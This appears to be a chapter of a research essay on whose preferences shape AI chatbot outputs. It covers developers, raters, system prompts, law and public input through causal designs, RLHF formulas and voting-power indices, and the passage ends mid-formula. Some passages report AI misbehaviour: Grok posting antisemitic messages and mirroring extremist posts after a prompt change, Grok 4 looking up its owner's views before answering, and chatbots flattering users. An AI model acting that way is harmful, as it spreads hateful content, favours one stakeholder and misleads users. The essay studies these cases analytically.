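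*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* suggests that even a fairly agreeable adviser mentions considerations that people had overlooked, and that people tend to overlook the ones that count against their first inclination. Users may also discount the flattery. After talking to the system, participants were more certain of their choices, but on average they had moved away from their first inclination. Flattery alone could have made them more certain, but it would also have made them more attached to that inclination.

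## Can the developer's influence be separated from that of raters and training data?

A researcher can change what a user wants by editing one sentence of a prompt, but outsiders can't change what OpenAI wants and seldom know what that is on a particular question. Much of the developer's influence also passes through the training text, the raters and the standing instructions, which are the things a researcher would like to compare it with.

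Suppose a developer wants shorter answers. It tells its raters to favour brevity, they pick the short answers, and training makes the model brief. The raters' choices are then a mediator, and controlling for them would remove the developer's influence from the estimate, just as controlling for the developer removed the public's in the media example. But raters also have their own preferences. If they like polite refusals and their guidelines don't mention refusals, the model may refuse more often even though the developer never wanted that.

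It helps to separate two questions. One is how the outputs would differ if the developer had wanted something else and chosen its data, raters and instructions accordingly. The other is how they would differ if other people had done the rating under the same guidelines. The two effects needn't add up to 100 percent, because a rater who follows the guidelines contributes to both.

### What stands in for a developer's preferences

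Researchers can't poll a company, so they rely on proxies for its preferences. A published specification such as Anthropic's constitution is the most detailed of these, but it is still general. It can list both frankness and care as goals without specifying how fully a model should answer a question about splinting a finger, so researchers have to guess the company's preference in each case. A company may also revise its specification to fit what its model already does, which would reverse the direction of influence.

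A *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, is more concrete evidence of what the developer wants. But it leaves out everything the developer achieved through training, because a model that already behaves as the developer wants doesn't need to be told to. A system prompt can also contain instructions the company didn't want. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, the company blamed an employee who had acted without permission and promised to publish its system prompts from then on. If that account is right, the prompt reflected the employee's preference rather than xAI's.

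Public statements can be more specific, but they may be strategic. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that Musk calls Grok politically neutral and has complained in public about particular answers. The complaints are better evidence of what he wants in a given case, but they cover only the answers that annoyed him, and the staff who train the model may not share his views.

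### Comparing models from different developers

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) compared 19 models from eight countries. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures, in as many of the six official United Nations languages as it supported. In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked how favourable the writer seemed towards the figure, from "very negative" to "very positive". They averaged the ratings for figures who shared a political label, using 61 labels such as support for the European Union.

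American models prompted in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favorably than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did. The Chinese models rated Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders more favorably. However, the two groups differed in prompt language as well as developer, and the same model's ratings also varied with the language of the question.

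Comparing only American models in English removes that problem. Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures associated with equality and minority rights, and xAI's Grok to those associated with national sovereignty and central authority. But the models still differed in training text, size and release date. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models also resembled xAI's, while Meta's resembled Google's, and it isn't obvious that the politics of these companies' leaders would predict that grouping.

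The larger gap is that the study doesn't measure the creators' ideology. It has the outputs in the basic equation but not the preferences, so it can't establish congruence, let alone influence. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to identify causes, because companies disclose too little about how they build their models, but their title implies a stronger finding. Each model also rated its own descriptions, so two models could write equally warm descriptions and still score differently because one is more likely to rate warm text as positive.

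### Five models and the Japanese Communist Party

Agreement between developers' models can be as hard to interpret as disagreement. The Japanese experiment mentioned in the previous section is an example. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, sent 36,300 requests to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI during the last week of Japan's 2026 election campaign. Each request came from an invented voter, who gave a gender, a region and an urban or rural home, and asked which of 11 parties to support. Most of the voters also stated a left- or right-leaning position on one of 12 issues. The prompt included an instruction to search the web first.

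Because the researchers combined these details in every possible way, they could estimate the effect of each one separately. Changing the policy position moved recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, compared with 0.5 to 7 for the demographic details. Opposing an amendment to Japan's pacifist constitution made a Communist Party recommendation 37 to 98 points more likely, depending on the model. When no position was stated, four of the five models recommended the Communists less than 2 percent of the time, and the fifth did so 7 percent of the time.

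These effects don't explain why the models recommended the Communist Party so often. At least one other party shared each of its left-leaning positions. The Communists had declared themselves neutral on relations with China, as had the governing Liberal Democrats. Even so, asking for friendlier relations raised Communist recommendations by 60 points in GPT-5 Mini and 42 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

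Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to the Japanese Communist Party's website and newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*, being open to AI companies' programs, while major Japanese news outlets block them. Party websites, mainly the Communists', were the leading type of source in 42 percent of GPT-5 Mini's answers, and national newspapers in 13 percent. When the researchers asked models to sort web pages into journalism and public relations, the models often labelled *Akahata* as journalism. This is not clearly a mistake, because the site looks and reads like any other newspaper's.

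If this explanation is right, the outputs matched what Communist supporters wanted for reasons that had little to do with them. No developer had to favour the party, and the newspapers were protecting their copyright. A study comparing the recommendations with those supporters' wishes would find a close fit on left-leaning profiles, although the recommendations might have been the same had the supporters wanted something else. Party officials, however, may have had some real influence even if they never thought about chatbots, because they keep the site open, presumably to win readers.

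This explanation is only partly convincing. The researchers repeated the experiment in March with web search switched off, and left-leaning positions still raised Communist recommendations in all four models. The effect weakened substantially in Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini but held up in the other two. Among larger models, it was 56 points with search and 60 without for GPT-5.4, and 43 and 42 for Claude Opus 4.6. Live searches can't explain the effect that remained with search off, though the party's open pages might have entered the training text earlier.

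The citations also don't match the results well. Grok drew mostly on national newspapers, which should have prevented the pattern, yet it showed the largest effect of the constitutional question. The sources changed in only one comparison, between Grok with and without access to posts on X, and the Communists' share differed by one point. Nobody varied whether news sites blocked AI companies. The agreement among three rival companies makes it unlikely that any one developer's politics produced the pattern, but the proposed cause is still a plausible guess.

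### One model before and after training

A cleaner comparison uses two versions of the same underlying model. Developers first train a *base model* to continue text from the internet and other sources. They then turn it into a chat model through *post-training*, which uses examples of good answers and usually human preferences. Some companies publish both versions. A difference between them can't come from the original text alone, because both learned from it.

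Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven such pairs from American, French and Chinese developers. They described disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. They also asked which had acted *less* justifiably, swapped the countries' roles, and kept the 31 scenarios in which the answers were usually consistent. Scores are in log-odds, with 0 meaning no lean for or against China.

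Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 before post-training and +2.91 after, and the later score means odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. The model showed a similar lean when the researchers replaced the real countries with invented ones, preferring the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" and ranking "Bretherland" last. In six of the seven pairs, the model moved towards what the researchers count as its maker's side. Seven fair coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven one time in eight.

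For Western models, though, "the maker's side" means only *against China*. Mistral, the one French model, leaned against France when prompted in English and favoured it only when prompted in French. Three of the four Chinese models moved in China's direction, but only Qwen ended up clearly favouring it. The base models' apparent neutrality may also be partly an effect of the test, which can detect a preference only if the model is likely to answer "A" or "B". Mistral's base model put less than 0.1% of its probability on those two answers.

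Even a shift as large as Qwen's doesn't show whose preference produced it. Alibaba may have wanted it, its raters may have shared a worldview, or the shift may be a by-product of training for something else. Bladon and Bent say their data can't distinguish a deliberate aim from a side effect. The "humans" in their title could refer to any of several groups.

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, looked inside a single model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier work had used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. With **h** for the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at one layer, and **w** for that direction,

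partisan score = **h** · **w**

Republican tweets typically score positive and Democratic tweets negative. Tam gave the base version and the trained version 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Medicare for All would". The base version's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, and the trained version's from −0.01 to 0.39. The base version continued the Medicare sentence with "be a disaster for the American people" and called Donald Trump's presidency "a disaster for the environment", while the trained version described the policy neutrally and listed key aspects of the presidency.

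Tam then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, of which only a few are active at once. Five features corresponded to recognisable partisan content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or advocacy of progressive laws. They were occasionally active in the base version but inactive in the trained one on all 84 prompts. Tam also strengthened individual features while each version was writing. With the anti-Biden feature strengthened, the base version called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the trained version still gave a balanced description.

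Tam concludes that training cut the causal route from the model's partisan knowledge to its text but left the knowledge in place. Training may only have weakened that route. The strongest push along the anti-Biden feature moved the partisan score by 1.46, whereas a push of the same nominal strength along the whole partisan direction moved it by 12. Earlier work had found that such pushes could reverse the trained model's stance. The fourfold narrowing of the scores is also hard to interpret, because the direction came from the trained version and, Tam warns, may not have the same partisan meaning in the base version.

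Post-training made Llama's political text more neutral in one study and pushed most models further from neutrality in the other. These results seem to conflict, but the studies used different tests. Tam's unfinished sentences allow a balanced answer, while the other test makes the model choose between two countries. A model can have learned to avoid taking sides and still favor one when it has to choose.

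The comparison shows that something after the first stage of training made Llama's default answers balanced. Meta may have asked for balance, or raters may have liked it, or tidy lists of arguments may have scored well as "helpful" without anyone thinking about politics. Tam attributes the change to human feedback, but the trained version had also learned to follow instructions, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of that learning from the effect of feedback.

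### How raters' choices enter a model

In the usual form of RLHF, the raters' choices first train a *reward model*, a program that gives each answer a score. The standard assumption is that the difference between two answers' scores, *r*, determines how often raters prefer one to the other:

Pr(raters choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If 60 percent of raters choose A, the difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The developer then trains the chat model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. If *β* is the strength of the penalty, the ideal solution to this problem is

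odds of A after training = odds of A before × (raters' odds for A)^(1/*β*)

The raters' odds are the number of raters who choose A divided by the number who choose B. The table is for a model that was equally likely to give either answer before training.

| Raters who prefer A | Model gives A if *β* = 1 | Model gives A if *β* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% |
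| 70% | 70% | 99.98% |

With the weaker penalty, the model almost always gives the answer that a modest majority of raters prefers. Raising support from 60 to 70 percent hardly matters, while dropping it to 40 percent reverses the result. A study that found no effect from a small change in the rater pool might have tested only answers with a comfortable majority.

The formula also shows why the three influences are hard to separate. The first term comes mostly from the training text, the second from the raters, and the exponent from the developer. If the model gave A only 10 percent of the time before training and 60 percent of raters prefer A, the trained model will give A 14 percent of the time with *β* = 1 and 87 percent with *β* = 0.1. The raters' opinions are the same in both cases, but the developer's choice of *β* changes how much they count, so no single percentage describes the raters'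 share, as with the two locks on violent fiction.

Real reward models only approximate this. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined an open-source reward model before and after training on 160,800 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset. The model's agreement with the human choices rose from 57 to 74 percent, so it still preferred the rejected answer in 26 percent of pairs. In 8 percent of pairs, it had agreed with the human choice before this training but no longer did.

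Some of those human choices were probably careless or ambiguous. Revel and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as an independent judge, and it agreed with the raters on 86 percent of the pairs where the reward model had always agreed with them, but on only 34 percent of the pairs where the reward model never had. Two separately trained models therefore judged "helpful" and "harmless" in similar ways that sometimes differed from the raters' judgments. Whatever the reason, the reward model does not reflect some of the raters' choices, and the chatbot may reflect even fewer of them.

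The study shows that these choices together changed the scores, but not what a different group of raters would have done, because the raters were the same throughout. To find out, a developer could have two groups of raters judge the same answers under each of two sets of guidelines, then train four otherwise identical models, one on each set of judgments. The difference between groups would measure the raters' own influence, and the difference between guidelines would measure the part of the developer's influence that passes through raters.

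### Following changes in Grok's instructions

Changing a system prompt is much quicker than retraining, and when a company publishes its prompts, outsiders can see what changed. In early July 2025, xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated. Fortune (2025) dates the change to Monday 7 July, and Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) dates it to the weekend before. Grok then posted antisemitic messages, and xAI removed the line about political incorrectness on Tuesday 8 July.

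In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company later said that a code update late on 7 July had accidentally restored outdated instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*, the instructions made Grok mirror the tone of users' posts on X, even extremist ones. The company also said that the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

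If so, the change in behavior came from the instructions and not from a change in training. But the users' posts also mattered, because they supplied what the chatbot mirrored. The episode also separates the effect of a developer's *action* from the influence of its *preference*. xAI says it did not want these outputs, so they are evidence that its instructions affect what Grok writes, not that Grok does what xAI wants.

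Another case comes closer to showing that a developer's preference changed an output. A user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk objected and promised to fix it by the morning. The new answer was low fertility rates, which matches a concern he has stated, as WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts. Musk's preference preceded the new answer, and he had the power to change Grok. However, this is a single question that became news because the answer changed, and one answer can differ between runs by chance.

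In a more systematic test, The New York Times put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time. Because the reporters reran the questions themselves, the news and users' behaviour could not change along with the instructions. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that by the 11 July version, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues.

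This is good evidence that the instructions changed the answers, but weaker evidence that the answers followed Musk's preferences. He had complained that Grok was too "woke", and a third of the answers moved in the direction he had complained about. The counts also don't show how far each answer moved. An instruction to distrust the media doesn't state a position on abortion, so the model's training determines how such an instruction affects its answers on abortion.

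Grok 4, which xAI released the same month, showed that a published prompt may not explain a model's behavior. Users noticed that it searched for Musk's views before answering controversial questions, but not before answering a question about the best type of mango. Its system prompt didn't tell it to do this and called for sources representing all sides. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports the most likely explanation, from the programmer Simon Willison, which is that the model had information that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI.

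To the extent that Grok 4 adopted what it found in Musk's posts, Musk influenced its answers, whether or not anyone intended it, because different posts would have led to different answers. The influence was direct, since it passed through no other person's choice. A researcher who compared system prompts would have missed it. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* reports that xAI responded by instructing Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. The developer's instruction was thus meant to reduce its owner's influence, which is a problem for any study that treats developer and owner as one stakeholder.

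### Which designs identify the developer's influence?

A design identifies an effect if no other possible cause of the result changes at the same time. By that standard, the designs differ a good deal in what they can establish.

| Design | What changes | What it can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Models from different developers | Data, raters, instructions, size and date | No cause, though a pattern may suggest one |
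| Base and chat versions of one model | Everything in post-training | The effect of post-training as a whole |
| One training recipe, different raters | The raters' choices | The raters' influence under those guidelines |
| One model, different system prompts | The instructions | The effect of the instructions |

None of these methods measures the developer's whole influence. That would require the developer to want something different and rebuild the model accordingly, which outsiders can't do. Outsiders can come closest if they have a developer preference recorded before the instructions changed, evidence that the preference caused the change, and a way to run the same model under both versions. They could then estimate the causal effect of that preference through the instructions, which are only one route for the developer's influence.

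That estimate isn't a minimum for the developer's total influence, because instructions can work against training. A company might train a model to be cautious, find it too cautious, and add a line to the prompt telling it to be less so. The line would make the answers franker, so a researcher who studied only the prompt would conclude that the company had pushed the model towards frankness, even if the model was still more cautious than it would have been without the company's training.

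## Do the public's preferences reach AI systems, and by what route?

The public nearly always influences an AI system indirectly, through someone who can change it. This influence has four main routes.

| Route | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Formal public input | A developer asks people what they want, turns the answers into rules and trains a model on them |
| Law | Voters move legislators, who pass a law, and developers change their models to comply |
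| Customers' choices | Users leave a chatbot they dislike for one they prefer |
| Anticipation | A developer expects people to object or leave, and changes the model first |

Each route is a chain, and if one link is missing, nothing gets through. Most of the evidence covers only one link.

### Replacement and anticipation

In *Dynamic Representation* (1995), the political scientists James Stimson, Michael MacKuen and Robert Erikson asked whether policy in the United States follows changes in public opinion. They described two mechanisms. Voters can replace officials with others whose views are closer to their own. Officials who want to stay in office can also notice that opinion is shifting and adjust before the election, which the three called *rational anticipation*. In simplified form, their model is

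policy = *a* + *b* × recent opinion + *c* × who holds office + error

Replacement is the part of public opinion's effect on policy that comes from changing who holds office. The slope *b* is the effect that remains when the officeholders stay the same, which the study interprets as anticipation. The study found that policy responded to opinion in both houses of Congress, the presidency and even the unelected Supreme Court, though the mix of mechanisms varied. One weakness of this interpretation is that *b* would also rise if a senator changed her mind because she read the same news as her voters, not because she anticipated their reaction.

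Customers who switch providers are like voters who replace an official, and a developer that changes its model to keep its customers is like an official who changes position before voters replace them. Suppose two chatbots share a market and every user asks the same number of medical questions.

| | Frank chatbot | Cautious chatbot | Full answers across all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 40% of users, 80% full answers | 60% of users, 40% full answers | 56% |
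| Half the cautious chatbot's users switch | 70% of users, 80% full answers | 30% of users, 40% full answers | 68% |
| Nobody switches, because the cautious developer adjusts first | 40% of users, 80% full answers | 60% of users, 60% full answers | 68% |

When users switch from one chatbot to another, neither chatbot changes, so an audit that put the same questions to both before and after would find no responsiveness, even though users now get more of what they want. If the developer instead adjusts its chatbot before users leave, the audit would detect the change, but anyone who counted departing customers would conclude that users had no power.

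Switching AI systems differs from voting in several ways. An election gives everyone the same government, including those who voted against it, whereas a customer who switches changes only the answers she gets. Votes count equally, but a company that buys 10,000 subscriptions matters more to a developer than someone on a free plan. Customers also leave because of price or speed, and the developer may not know why they left.

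A more serious problem is that many of the people an AI system affects are not its customers. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who asks for a letter that plays on the insecurities of his neighbour John, to turn him against the mayor. John has the most reason to want a refusal, but he can't take his business elsewhere. If he lives in another country, he can't vote for the legislators who regulate OpenAI either. Under OpenAI's rule, the model should refuse and offer to write a letter that isn't aimed at one person. John presumably gets what he would want, but this congruence doesn't show that people like him influenced the rule.

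No study appears to have traced either mechanism from the public's preferences to changes in a model's answers, but companies' own documents offer hints. According to the April version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode" since the first version came out in May 2024, and the company was exploring how to allow erotica for adults. The requests had evidently reached OpenAI, but the October version still limited erotica to special contexts, such as medical or historical ones.

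Anticipation of public reaction is even harder to detect. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists three goals, one of which is to "maintain OpenAI's license to operate". A company with that goal has a reason to avoid angering the public or governments. But the goal doesn't show which answers would change if the public were less easily angered. To find out, a researcher would need internal records, or a shift in public opinion that reached the developer while everything else stayed the same.

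### The route through law

Law can bind a developer that doesn't care what the public thinks. OpenAI instructs its models to stay within applicable law, which may depend on where the user and the developer are. If a local law requires a model to leave out something the company's rules would allow, the model must say in each affected response what kind of information is missing and why. A researcher could in principle count these notices by country to estimate how much the law changes the answers.

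That would cover only the second half of the route. Gilens and Enns disagree about the first half, from public opinion to the law, and data on 1,779 policies have not settled the disagreement. The notices would also miss any legal requirement that a developer had written into its general rules, which would give users elsewhere answers that fit a law they had no vote on. No study appears to have traced a public preference through a law to a changed answer.

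### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Researchers have made the most progress with formal public input. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the public to help write a constitution for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 US adults took part, in a sample that matched the country by age, gender, income and geography. The researchers screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data.

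Participants voted on statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that a constitution couldn't deliver, 275 statements remained. To choose among these, they divided the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and calculated, for each statement,

consensus = share of group 1 who agree × share of group 2 who agree

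A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to be included. If 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other agreed with a statement, it would score 0.72 and be narrowly excluded, although at least 80 percent of all participants supported it. The threshold was therefore much higher than a majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

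The resulting constitution contains things that few people object to, and most statements had broad support. An open question produces less agreement. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed short written answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Truthfulness came up in 49 percent of the answers, and most other values came up in fewer than a quarter. These findings can both be true, because people easily agree that an AI should be respectful, and someone who writes 40 words isn't rejecting every value they leave out.

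But some of the disagreement was real. Some people used "truthfulness" to mean claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted to hear unpopular views. Some wanted guardrails that others wanted removed. There is no single public preference for a model to follow on such questions.

About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. The researchers then trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the training text, the human feedback and the random seeds.

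The two models scored almost the same on a broad test of knowledge (72.3 percent for the public's model and 72.4 for the company's) and on school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2). The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, with a comparatively large difference for disability. Human raters found the two about equally helpful. The company's model scored 22 points higher on a separate safety rating, a barely significant difference. Huang and colleagues label that score "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it isn't clear which model did better.

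The researchers also tested the two models with prompts written to bring out differences between them. When they asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, and the company's model refused to answer.

On the survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used to compare models with the American public, the public's model was 2 to 3 percentage points *less* similar than the company's to every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give political opinions more often, in line with the principles about impartiality. People may want a chatbot that keeps out of politics, and it would then score lower on an opinion audit because it did what they wanted.

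In the experiment, the votes largely determined which statements went into the constitution, so different votes would have produced a different constitution. The comparison of the two models shows that a different constitution changes the outputs. The experiment therefore appears to be the closest anyone has come to tracing the public's preferences to changed outputs, though in a research model.

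The second part is weaker than it looks. The researchers swapped the whole constitution, so they can't tell which principle caused which difference. Anthropic's constitution also repeated some ideas (the word "harmless" appears six times), while the researchers merged similar statements in the public's version. Such differences in form might change a model whatever the public wanted. Comparing constitutions from two groups who wanted different things, written up in the same way, would be more informative. Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of whether a model follows its principles. According to *C3AI* (2025), a paper on how to write and test constitutions, nobody had yet investigated how far a model follows any particular one.

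The researchers had some influence too. They wrote 21 statements to start the voting, seven of which came from Anthropic's principles. They also stopped adding the public's most popular statements once they had 95 ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's constitution.

### OpenAI's survey

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All of them could read English, and they didn't read the Model Spec. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts, which OpenAI had chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. A version of GPT-5 then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and it agreed with the participants about 80 percent of the time.

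That figure measures congruence, and it may be too high. OpenAI notes that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the rules. A model with that training might agree with people whatever the Model Spec said. A ranking by the same model without the Model Spec would show how much of the 80 percent depended on the document.

The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers turned them into proposed changes, partly by hand and partly with an AI model, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. OpenAI says that, under its usual procedure, anyone at the company can suggest a change and staff from several departments approve the final text. The company didn't check its final proposals with the participants.

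OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the project, lists three of the proposals.

| Proposal | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| State that political content for a broad audience is allowed whatever the topic | Adopted |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Not adopted, because of the risk of targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred until the company has done more research and product work |

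The adopted change to the political wording appears in the October Model Spec, but it may not have changed any answers. According to OwnYourAI, the old wording already allowed general persuasive content, and the new wording mostly made this clearer. OpenAI also acknowledges that training can lag behind the Model Spec. The company has since published tests of how well successive models comply with each section, but a model may comply better for reasons unrelated to the survey.

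Other parts of the document changed in the same period. In April, the recommended reply to a request for posts stirring up anti-government feeling among young Britons was a plain refusal. By October, the refusal also offered to write about the economy for a broad audience. This change fits the adopted proposal, but OpenAI may have made it for another reason.

Consulting people doesn't guarantee them any influence. OpenAI consulted its participants about erotica, and a large share of them supported it, as many users had before them, but the rule still hadn't changed by October. People can also have influence without being consulted, as can happen when a developer anticipates public anger.

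OpenAI had reasons for not simply doing what participants wanted. Participants judged one answer at a time and didn't have to weigh children's safety or the effects of mass political targeting. Many favoured more tailored political content, but they ranked answers from the point of view of the person asking. The survey wasn't designed to collect the views of people in John's position, who would receive the letters.

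The one adopted proposal in the table matched what OpenAI already intended. If a developer accepts only proposals it already agrees with, every change will have public support, but the public will have influenced little beyond which unclear passages got attention. Three proposals are too few to show whether OpenAI works this way. So far, OpenAI has published evidence that traces the public's preferences only as far as a change to a document.

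### Letting an AI model speak for each person

Consulting people takes a lot of their time. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested AI representatives that interview a person and then argue on that person's behalf. In the study, 746 Americans went through three processes in random order. Each process divided a budget among four priorities in AI safety. On privacy, for example, the priorities included limiting government surveillance and collecting less data.

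| Process | How the person takes part | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Debates with four AI agents that play other people | 7.6 |
| AI representative | Gives an interview to an AI agent, which then debates for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gives an interview to an AI model, which writes the budget on its own | 6.1 |

All three processes used the person's views, so the study doesn't compare having public input with having no public input. None involved discussion with other humans.

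Anthis and colleagues report that the representatives recovered 68 percent of the difference in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 percent of the difference in perceived fairness. The 68 percent matches the results of a separate satisfaction questionnaire, but on the ratings in the table, the representatives recovered 0.8 of 1.5 points, or 53 percent.

Satisfaction is also weak evidence of influence. In an earlier trial, AI-simulated people discussed written policy statements and were so easily satisfied that every discussion ended at the first opportunity. The researchers switched to budgets because more money for one priority means less for another. The human participants' own preferred budgets also shifted, by an average of 15.4 percentage points in the direct discussion and 13.9 with a representative. Someone who is content with the final budget may therefore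 have come to prefer it during the process.

Anthis and colleagues measured influence only with simulated people, in 5,947 discussions. Their measure was

similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences between the two budgets

If a simulated person wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, and the group settles on 25 percent for each priority, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. Half their sum is 20, so the similarity is 80.

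This measures congruence, so an agent with no effect on the discussion would also score 80 if the group happened to choose an even split. However, the researchers assigned the agents' instructions at random, and the final budget was closer to a simulated person's wishes when their agent was told to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Longer messages could hardly move the budget towards a preference that had no effect on it, so the preferences must have had some influence. To measure how much, the researchers would have to change one person's preference and rerun the discussion.

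The study ends at a recommended policy, and no developer changed a model because of these budgets. Agents built on Claude Opus 5 got closer to what their simulated people wanted than agents built on any of the four other models, and those built on Mistral Large did worst. If a developer collected public input in this way, each person's influence could depend partly on which company's model represented them.

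## Can influence be calculated by rerunning the system with different preferences?

A researcher with access to an AI system can give it the same case twice and change only what one stakeholder wants. The prompt experiments did this for users. Researchers can't rerun Congress's 2001 vote on the tax cuts with poorer Americans wanting something else, so Gilens and Enns had to compare different policies, on which the income groups' preferences were too alike to separate. Voting theorists have long used the same idea, recounting imaginary elections to calculate how much power a rule gives each voter.

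### How often one vote decides

*Decisiveness* is the probability that changing one participant's preference, with all others held fixed, changes the outcome. Suppose three raters decide by majority vote whether a chatbot should answer a question.

| Raters 2 and 3 vote | Result if rater 1 votes yes | Result if rater 1 votes no | Is rater 1 decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | Yes | Yes | No |
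| Yes, no | Yes | No | Yes |
| No, yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No, no | No | No | No |

If each rater is equally likely to vote either way, the four rows are equally likely and rater 1 is decisive in 1/2 of cases. Her probability of *success*, meaning that she gets the result she voted for, is higher, at 3/4. She always succeeds in the middle two rows, and she succeeds half the time in the other two, when the other raters happen to agree with her.

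Decisiveness calculated on the assumption that every pattern of votes is equally likely is the *Banzhaf index*, after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, who published it in 1965. With *n* voters,

Banzhaf index = number of patterns of the other votes in which the voter is decisive / 2^(*n* − 1)

With three voters, each voter's index is 2/4. With five it is 6/16, or 0.375, because the other four split evenly in 6 of their 16 possible voting patterns. Averaging over patterns also answers part of Abizadeh's objection to measuring power by whether someone makes a difference. When all five voters agree, none is decisive, but each still has an index of 0.375.

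Two people with the same decisiveness can have very different chances of success. Suppose the chatbot answers only if the user, the business running it and the developer all say yes. Each is decisive when the other two say yes, which happens in 1/4 of cases. A user who wants an answer succeeds 1/4 of the time, while a user who wants a refusal always succeeds. *Success versus decisiveness* (2004), an article on voting rules in the European Union's Council of Ministers, warns that the Banzhaf index hides this difference, which matters to anyone who cares more about one kind of result than the other.

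### Power and luck

The political theorist Brian Barry separated power from luck in his 1980 article *Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?* As Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, explain, he defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the amount by which trying raises it. So

success = decisiveness + luck

Barry holds that a person has more power the more opposition they can overcome. If Mexico's interests match those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier but not more powerful.

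Each of the three raters has success of 3/4 and decisiveness of 1/2, which leaves 1/4 for luck. For rater 1, this is the probability that she votes with the winning side but her vote makes no difference. Van den Brink and Steffen (2012), in *On the Measurement of Success and Satisfaction*, point out that this version of luck comes from Laruelle and Valenciano, and that Barry, writing earlier, was describing someone who doesn't act at all. If rater 1 abstained and a coin toss settled ties, she would get her way half the time, so by Barry's wording her luck is 1/2 and voting adds only 1/4. Laruelle and Valenciano's version fits the definition of decisiveness used here, which compares two votes rather than a vote with an abstention.

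If a developer decides everything and a user agrees with it in 90 percent of cases, the user's success is 0.9. Her decisiveness is 0, because the outputs would be the same whatever she wanted, so all of her success is luck.

A well-known formula would give the wrong answer here. When every pattern of votes is equally likely,

2 × success = 1 + decisiveness

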